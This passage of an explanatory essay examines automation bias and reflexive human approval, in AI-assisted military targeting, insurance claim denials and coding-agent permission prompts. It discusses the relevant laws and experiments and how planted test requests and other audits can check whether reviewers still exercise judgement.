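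The pace of strikes alone doesn't show how many people review targets or how long they spend on each. Newsmax cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. If each target needed a 30-minute check, 19 to 32 people working eight-hour shifts could do the work, and a large military could easily staff that. One person spending a minute on each target could also keep up. O'Connor writes that the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up, which is plausible, but the published numbers don't prove it.

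The worst known mistake of the campaign may have had little to do with the speed of approval. A Pentagon investigation's preliminary finding was that an American cruise missile had probably hit a primary school in Minab, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*. The strike killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. Sources familiar with the findings said the coordinates were out of date. Public satellite images show that the building had been separate from the military site next door since about 2017.

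In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike on the school exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but Banker notes that it is unclear whether AI played any part. If the preliminary account holds up, a reviewer who spent half an hour confirming that the missile's coordinates matched the database would still have approved the strike, but might have stopped it after looking at a recent picture of the building for 20 seconds.

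### A time budget for 100 targets

Suppose a commander receives 100 proposed targets. One reviewer could check them all in about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each, but would need 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour shifts, at 30 minutes each.

Half an hour is an illustration, not an official standard, but it is long enough to ask for a newer image, compare a second source and find out who else is in the building. If ten of the 100 targets are mistakes and reviewers find all ten during the longer check, the army does five hours of checking for each mistaken strike it avoids. Few commanders would defend saving those five hours if someone presented the choice this way.

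If the commander still has only one reviewer and one shift, the reviewer could spend 33 minutes sorting all 100 targets and use the remaining time to give 14 of them a full check. The other 86 have to wait. If the commander instead lets strikes on those 86 go ahead because nobody has objected, she is running a veto arrangement.

The commander could also add reviewers. Seven could check all 100 targets properly in a shift, but they need access to separate sources, or they will only add signatures based on the same information. The load estimate for coding agents also applies here, except that a commander can't use a sandbox to reduce the number of requests. She can only narrow the list of targets that the software may propose.

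### What experiments have measured

Experiments on weapon decisions mostly test how people respond to a machine's advice. Cummings argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in command and control, where conditions change quickly and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

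Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared approve-first and veto arrangements in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation*. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. They worked by hand, approved the computer's proposals, or let the computer act unless they objected. The computer's advice was always right for half of them and right 95% of the time for the rest. Approving proposals had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. This is only modest support for approve-first arrangements, because the sample was tiny and no lives were at stake.

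*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated strikes, with 558 participants. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol, said which it had been, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their minds. The advice was random, but when it contradicted people's decisions, they reversed them in most cases. They were right about 70% of the time before the advice and about 50% afterwards, which is no better than chance.

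Participants had little except a fading memory to judge by, so deferring to a confident adviser was more reasonable for them than it would be for an operator with a clear picture. But they had already formed their own view, whereas an operator normally sees the software's proposal first and may never form one.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The study compared different people, so it doesn't prove that a short course would make an operator trust AI more. But an army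 should test its operators after basic training instead of assuming that any training helps.

None of these studies was designed to measure whether care declines over hundreds of confirmations. The participants weren't on a long shift, and most of them weren't soldiers. The experiments are good evidence that automation bias is present from the first target. An army that wants to know what happens after hundreds of targets has to rely on studies of warnings, rare targets and long watches, or measure its own operators.

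### Drill, feedback and rank

Reflexive approval is nearly always a fault in a developer, but armies deliberately train some reflexes because a crew that stops to deliberate about a real missile may die before it decides. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to respond quickly to a symbol on a screen, but its response should also have depended on whether the symbol made sense. Exercises therefore need to include false alarms, so that crews practise holding fire as often as firing.

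Feedback on strike approvals is also slower and more one-sided. A developer who approves a bad command may see a build fail within minutes, but an operator may never learn who was in the vehicle she approved striking. If the assessment after a strike records only that the weapon hit what it was aimed at, a hit on the wrong building looks like a success. A mistaken rejection is much easier to notice, because the vehicle drives away and someone may ask why. An operator who learns only from what she sees will gradually become more willing to approve. To correct this, an army has to investigate whether the targets in a sample of approved strikes were correctly identified, and tell the people who approved the strikes what it found.

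Rank and tempo both make operators more likely to approve a strike. To reject a target, a junior operator has to disagree with the software, the analysts who passed it on and the commander who wants it struck. One of the officers who spoke to +972 described constant pressure from above to produce more targets. A commander can reduce this pressure by letting anyone in the sequence stop a strike without giving a reason, and by not judging staff on how many targets they approve. She can also make approval take more effort than rejection by requiring a written reason for each one, though the reasons will probably become routine if staff have to write hundreds a day.

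Nobody can undo a strike, so operators usually have to catch mistakes before release. Some missiles can be redirected or destroyed in flight, which gives operators a few more minutes to correct a mistake, but only if somebody keeps watching after pressing confirm.

### Automatic modes against missiles and against people

In missile defence, waiting for approval can defeat the purpose of the weapon. If ten missiles arrive within a minute, a single operator has six seconds for each. Singapore's delegate made this argument at UN talks in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). She said that when threats arrive in seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully while the system is running.

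Someone can still make a real decision earlier, when there is time to think and to find out which friendly aircraft are due. That person can choose when to turn on the automatic mode and limit it to objects with a certain speed, height and direction. The case for automatic mode is strongest during a heavy attack, after civilian and friendly aircraft have left the area. It was weak in Iraq in 2003, when friendly flights outnumbered missiles by thousands to one. The mode should turn itself off after a set time, so that the crew has to choose it again. Everyone who can give the battery an order should know which mode it is in.

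Using the same mode against people is much harder to justify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. This is tolerable if everything that fits the target profile is an incoming missile. But whether an army may lawfully attack a person depends on what he is doing. A fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender is protected, but he may look much the same to a sensor as he did a minute earlier.

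The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and regain its protection afterwards, but a warship's status doesn't change in this way.

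Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people also make terrible mistakes, especially when they are frightened or tired. At a meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference, Russia claimed that these weapons could reduce harm, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If a machine reliably made fewer mistakes than soldiers, that would be a serious argument against insisting on human approval. The evidence so far is thin and not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Other things may have changed in the same period, so AI didn't necessarily cause the increase.

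The consequences of waiting also differ. A late decision about an incoming missile can kill the people it is heading for. In a planned strike on a person, waiting usually means losing an opportunity that may come again. Soldiers under fire don't have time to wait, but a commander working through a list of targets does, and she has no good reason to give up that time for a veto arrangement.

### What the rules require of human judgement

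The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. An operator who approves every shot could meet this standard, as could a commander who only sets limits before a mission. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without making it clearer. The directive also exempts some supervised systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, including those that engage materiel targets to defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

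Governments negotiate on autonomous weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, a group of experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. In the chair's summary, these elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure that the weapons comply with the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States weakened the text, and that the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

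In November, the convention's members gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. They did not commit to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The elements therefore create no new legal duties for now, though the existing laws of war still apply.

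Even if the elements become binding, they are unlikely to require a person to approve every target. The ICRC told the group that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon itself. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement when they design, plan and activate a system. Before the group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record that it didn't read the text as requiring constant direct human control, according to another UN transcript.

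An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls on states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and to make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time. It also calls on them to train operators, give them screens they can understand and do what they can to prevent automation bias. Of these measures, the limit on engagements comes closest to limiting a reviewer's workload. The chair's proposal no longer included it by the September session, and the ICRC and several states asked for it to be restored.

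Much of the software that leads to reflexive approval may fall outside these rules. The 2025 draft covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. The chair later explained that this depends on what a system is capable of doing, so a Patriot would probably be covered even while its crew approved each launch, because it can also fire by itself. Maven proposes targets but doesn't fire, so it probably wouldn't be covered, and neither would Lavender as the officers described it. The Pentagon's directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons.

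The ICRC pointed out that the measures under discussion in September set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration. They also set no minimum time for checking a target and no maximum number of approvals per shift. A commander who wants such limits has to set them herself, preferably before the first target appears.

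## Testing whether approvals are still judgements

A limit on approvals per shift gives a reviewer time to think, but someone still has to check whether she uses that time. The approval rate is nearly useless for this. If 5 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer has an approval rate of 99.5%, and one who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%.

Chance variation in the number of harmful actions can hide a gap that small. If an average of 5 in 1,000 actions are harmful, one batch of 1,000 could easily contain two and the next eight, so even a perfect reviewer's approval rate would fall from 99.8% to 99.2%.

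### Time per decision

A team can identify some approvals given without careful reading by logging when each request appeared and when the reviewer answered. If a rested reviewer needs 40 seconds to explain what a script would do, someone who approves a new script after two seconds hasn't checked it. Two seconds may be enough for a request to list the files in a folder, so the team should compare each response time with the time needed to read that kind of request. A long response time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read carefully, because they may have been away from the screen.

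The American health insurer Cigna tracked how fast its doctors worked. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared each test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, it proposed a denial, and a company doctor signed off on it as part of a batch. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, and fifty denials took about ten seconds.

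One doctor signed 121,000 denials in the two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. But they can leave a patient with a bill. One man spent months contesting the denial of a $350 vitamin D test before an independent reviewer found the test had been necessary.

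The evidence against Cigna's account is fairly strong. The figures come from its own spreadsheets, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that the numbers represent denials. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. But the figures don't show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica later reported that a member of Congress had written to Cigna about its refusals to authorise treatment in advance, about 80% of which end in a reversal. That rate may not apply to PXDX, which covered other claims, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

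The process didn't require the doctors to open a file, and nothing in this account suggests that they had once read the files and then grown tired of it. A log of whether reviewers opened the evidence would therefore have been more useful than a log of only their speed.

### Runs of approvals

Even careful reviewers produce suspiciously long runs of approvals when harm is rare. If five in 1,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has a 37% chance of approving the next 200 requests in a row (0.995²⁰⁰). An alarm that goes off after 50 approvals in a row would flag nearly everyone.

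*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) suggests flagging long runs so that a second person can inspect them. This only works if she inspects enough requests. Suppose the first reviewer approved everything unseen, and about 1 in 200 requests was harmful. If the second reviewer checked 100 at random, there would be about a 61% chance that she found nothing harmful, even if she made no mistakes. She would have to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful request. If she can check only 100, she should choose the riskiest.

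### A rising approval rate among code reviewers

Yu and colleagues also studied whether people approve more as they gain experience. They used *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that others review before a project adopts them. Their data cover about seven months of 2025 and include 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The 400 reviewers had each written at least ten of these reviews, with a median of 17. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten stages.

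| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Habituation, growing workload and justified trust in the agents could each explain this pattern. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because line comments fell by 22%. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more.

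However, the rise in approvals may account for much of the fall in comments. Suppose reviewers never comment on specific lines of code they approve. The first average of 1.01 then comes entirely from the 72.1% of reviews that didn't approve, at 1.4 comments each. If those reviews still averaged 1.4 comments while their share fell to 57.6%, the overall average would drop to 0.81, accounting for nearly the whole decline. Reviewers do comment on some code they approve, so the effect is probably smaller, but the study doesn't separate the two kinds of review. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

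The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, so approval may have risen because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and tried to rule this out in other ways. In their statistical model, approval rose with a person's experience rather than with the date. But each reviewer's experience grows as the date advances, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two well. People who reviewed several agents also became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. One improved agent is therefore unlikely to explain the trend, but all three may have improved.

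In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone. This is equally consistent with reviewers becoming habituated to agents' code and with the agents getting better.

There are some signs of a growing workload. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of this was probably waiting time, so it may reflect a backlog, though people may also have left agents' code until last. Longer waits were not reliably linked with approval.

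The study is good evidence that approval rises with experience, but weak evidence of why. A team that sees the same trend could add equally difficult faulty changes to early and late reviews. If reviewers approve more in the late reviews but catch just as many of the faults, their trust is probably justified. If they catch fewer, the team can clear the backlog for a week and test again. A recovery in the catch rate would suggest that workload was the cause. The team could also track how often people later have to fix or remove approved code.

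### Differences between reviewers

Of the 400 reviewers, 52 never approved any agent's code and five approved all of it. The five may have seen only small, safe corrections, so their record doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. Some of the 52 may have worked on projects where they only commented and somebody else approved.

Two reviewers can be compared fairly only if they review the same requests. Suppose they separately answer the same 200 requests, and each rejects ten. If they chose at random, both would reject the same request 0.5 times on average (10 × 10 / 200). If both reject the same seven, they are clearly responding to something in the requests. If they have no rejections in common, they may be looking for different problems, or at least one of them may not be examining the requests.

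The team can make this comparison without knowing which requests are harmful, but the comparison won't find harmful requests that both reviewers miss. The team needs planted requests to find those.

### Planting false threats

Airports have long used a similar method called *threat image projection*, in which software adds an X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to a 1964 discussion of people who monitor radar or inspect industrial products.

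In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) explain that airports usually project images of threats onto the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report an item, she learns immediately whether it was a projection. If it was, she has to check the image again without it, because the bag could also contain a real threat.

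Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on projected threats were also more likely to find the real items, of which they caught 79% on average. But they caught a larger share of the projected threats, so planted tests are better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

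Anthropic used the same method when it showed each of 1,053 testers one dangerous command. A single test per person can give a good estimate for the group but almost no information about any individual.

To test its reviewers, a team needs a varied collection of harmful requests. It can use requests that people rightly rejected, actions that caused past incidents, and new requests from someone who tries to think like an attacker. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large collection that represents what people have to detect. The harness should pick the reviewer and the time at random, including late in the day, so that a fall in the catch rate can't be explained just by who works longest.

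Each harmful request should also have a harmless twin. If one request deletes the folder with customer data, its twin could delete a folder of temporary files. A reviewer who rejects both kinds at the same rate isn't telling them apart.

Planted requests also raise the share of requests that a reviewer should reject. If a team adds 20 to a stream of 1,000 that contains five harmful ones, that share rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. People find more targets when targets are less rare, so the reviewer may do better during the test than she would without it. Airports use projected threats partly for this reason. The team therefore can't test for a month, stop, and assume that the result still holds.

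The test mustn't put anything at risk. The harness should change only the text the reviewer sees, with no runnable command behind it, so nothing happens if she approves. It should keep the planted text away from the agent, which might otherwise act on it. After she answers, it should show her a notice that this was a test, followed by the real request. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when.

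Armies shouldn't plant false targets in a live weapon system. If an operator approves one and the safeguard fails, the weapon could hit whatever is really there. Even if the safeguard works, false targets may mislead other people who see them, and an operator who suspects a test may hesitate over a real missile. Armies should run these tests in exercises with the weapons disconnected. A unit can replay recorded sensor data that includes known mistakes, and give operators no more time than they would have in action, even if that is only the 20 seconds reported for Lavender's targets. Operators in an exercise know that nobody will die. They also expect something to happen, so the exercise should include long stretches of routine targets.

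### How many tests are enough

Small tests give very uncertain results. If a reviewer catches three of 20 planted requests, her catch rate is 15%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 3.2% to 37.9%. She would have only a 2.5% chance of catching three or more if her true rate were at the bottom of that range, and the same chance of catching three or fewer if it were at the top. The table shows how the range narrows as the number of planted requests increases.

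| Caught | Plausible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% |
| 15 of 100 | 9% to 24% |
| 30 of 200 | 10% to 21% |

A perfect score can mislead as well. If *m* is the share of harmful requests a reviewer misses, her chance of missing none of *n* tests is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

An approver who misses 14% of tests still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row, so a perfect score on 20 tests is compatible with a miss rate near 14%. She would need to pass 59 tests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that she misses less than 5%, and 299 to show that she misses less than 1%.

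A developer who answers 60 prompts a day, 2% of them planted as tests, would take about four months to answer 100 tests. A team of ten would take less than two weeks, but the team's average catch rate could hide one person who misses everything. To have a good chance of noticing that the average has fallen from 60% to 40%, the team would need about 100 tests before the fall and 100 after it.

Ranking individuals is even harder. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from ability rather than chance. When the average screener caught less than 90% of the threats, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. If the score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. In the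 last six months of the study, even 0.7 took 189 tests, because scores had risen and screeners differed less.

### Passing without reading

Reviewers who know how their employer checks them can learn to pass the checks without reviewing anything. The table gives the easiest way to do this for each check and a way to make it harder.

| Measure | How to satisfy it without reading | Countermeasure |
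|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Wait out the minimum time while doing something else. | Record whether she opened the evidence, and sometimes ask what the action would change. |
| Runs of approvals | Reject a harmless request now and then. | Have a colleague judge a sample of her rejections without knowing who made them. |
| Change with experience | Keep the approval rate steady with token rejections, and paste in stock comments. | Plant faults of equal difficulty over time, and check whether her comments fit the code. |
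| Differences between reviewers | Copy a colleague's answers. | Hide each answer until both have decided. |
| Planted requests | Learn what the tests look like, or warn colleagues. | Build tests from real requests and replace them often. |

Pairing each harmful test request with a harmless twin makes token rejections easy to spot. Suppose a reviewer rejects every thirtieth request without reading any of them. Her 97% approval rate is believable, but if she gets 30 harmful requests and their 30 twins, she will reject about one harmful request and one twin. Someone who reads the requests might reject 20 of the harmful ones and three of the twins.

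Stopping people from recognising the tests is harder. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 images with projected threats and found a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, in 34% of them. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. If screeners start looking for flaws in the picture, they could score well on the test and miss a real weapon.

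Details in a planted command can also reveal that it is a test, such as the name of a file that the project doesn't contain. Before using a set of tests, a team could mix 20 of them with 20 real requests and ask someone who hasn't seen them to pick out the tests. She would sort about 20 of the 40 correctly by guessing, so if she gets 30 right, the tests are too easy to recognise.

The image collection also becomes less useful over time. Average scores rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, and they couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. They suggest replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

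### What the law asks of a human check

A careless sign-off can also have legal consequences when the decision is about a person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. An organisation can't avoid these limits just by having an employee click a button. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes guidance from the British data protection regulator, the ICO, and its European counterparts that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. According to LexBlog, reviewers must also consider all the available data and any other relevant factors, and challenge the recommendation if necessary.

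British law has since made this explicit. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, dates the change to 5 February 2026. The ICO explains what it expects in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must:

- understand the system and its limits;
- look at the relevant data;
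- have the authority to change the outcome;
- act before the decision takes effect.

She must do this for every decision, so checking an occasional sample isn't enough. The organisation should also keep a record of her involvement. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager using a recruitment tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. His training tells him to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though he clicked on each one. His average time per candidate could look normal, so an auditor should compare how long he spends on each colour.

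A British employer in this position must either review every candidate properly or apply the safeguards for automated decisions, which include letting people contest the outcome. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that the draft leaves a loophole for a person who presses a button while the system makes the meaningful decisions. The ICO's example suggests that pressing a button wouldn't be enough. EPIC's concern is still reasonable in practice, because someone has to show that the reviewer didn't think, and rejected candidates can't see the log.

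EU law is stricter than British law about when an organisation may use automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions and giving people too little information. Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that the case concerned events between 2020 and 2022. Uber had suspended drivers it suspected of fraud. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with the decision and that people are now involved in such cases. It has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

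Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. It covers the reviewer's ability to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output, but it sets no minimum reading time or catch rate. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many uses, including employment, credit and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

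Most permission prompts from coding agents fall outside these rules, because a shell command isn't usually a decision about a person. But an agent may still handle personal data. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects companies to set approval thresholds in proportion to what an agent could do with that data.

### Blame for reflexive approval

The Dutch regulator fined the company, but the name in an approval log usually belongs to an employee. M.C. Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*. The employee absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

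Estimating the reviewer's workload helps to decide how much she is to blame. If her requests need 50 hours of review a week and she has ten, she was bound to miss things, and whoever set the workload is mainly responsible. At Cigna, doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. A former executive said the company's lawyers had approved the idea. An employee who has to work this way isn't careless in the ordinary sense, because she didn't choose it.

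But overload is a better excuse for missing a mistake than for claiming to have checked. If the former employees' account is right, a doctor who signed a letter saying a test wasn't medically necessary knew she hadn't opened the patient's file. Pressure from her employer makes this easier to forgive, but the patient was still told that a doctor had judged the test unnecessary when none had.

Excusing every overloaded reviewer also gives them less reason to complain about an impossible workload, so the organisation may not find out about it until something goes wrong. It is fairer to hold reviewers to duties they can fulfil, such as reporting that they can't keep up and not marking unread requests as reviewed.

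Besides "approve" and "reject", the software has to offer reviewers an answer such as "not reviewed", which keeps the action waiting or sends it to someone else. An organisation that doesn't offer this, or penalises reviewers who use it, has little right to blame them for approving actions they haven't reviewed.

### When a test fails

A single missed test isn't a reason to act against anyone. Even a reviewer who catches 90% of planted requests has an 88% chance of missing at least one out of 20. Before testing, a team should decide the lowest catch rate it will accept and how many tests it needs to be sure the rate is below that.

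If the catch rate really is too low, the team should first limit the damage by stopping irreversible actions or sending them to a rested reviewer. Then it should recheck past approvals. With a catch rate of 15% and five harmful actions in every 1,000 requests, reviewers would have approved about 42 of the 50 harmful actions in the last 10,000 requests. Nobody can recheck all 10,000 quickly, so the team should start with those where it can still prevent harm, for instance by changing a password that an agent may have leaked.

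The team should next find out why reviewers missed the test requests. Reviewers who can't explain a missed request even when rested need better information or training. For the others, the team should look at workload, the number of similar requests and the pressure to finish. It should change one of these at a time and test again with new requests.

At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score on projected threats must retrain, then pass an image test before they go back to screening. Retraining one person makes sense when she does much worse than colleagues on similar tests and has taken enough of them. If the whole team fails, retraining people one by one is unlikely to help, because the cause is probably something they share.

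If the catch rate stays low after several changes, the organisation should stop counting the sign-off as a safeguard. Until it has a better one, it should block any action whose harm it couldn't undo.
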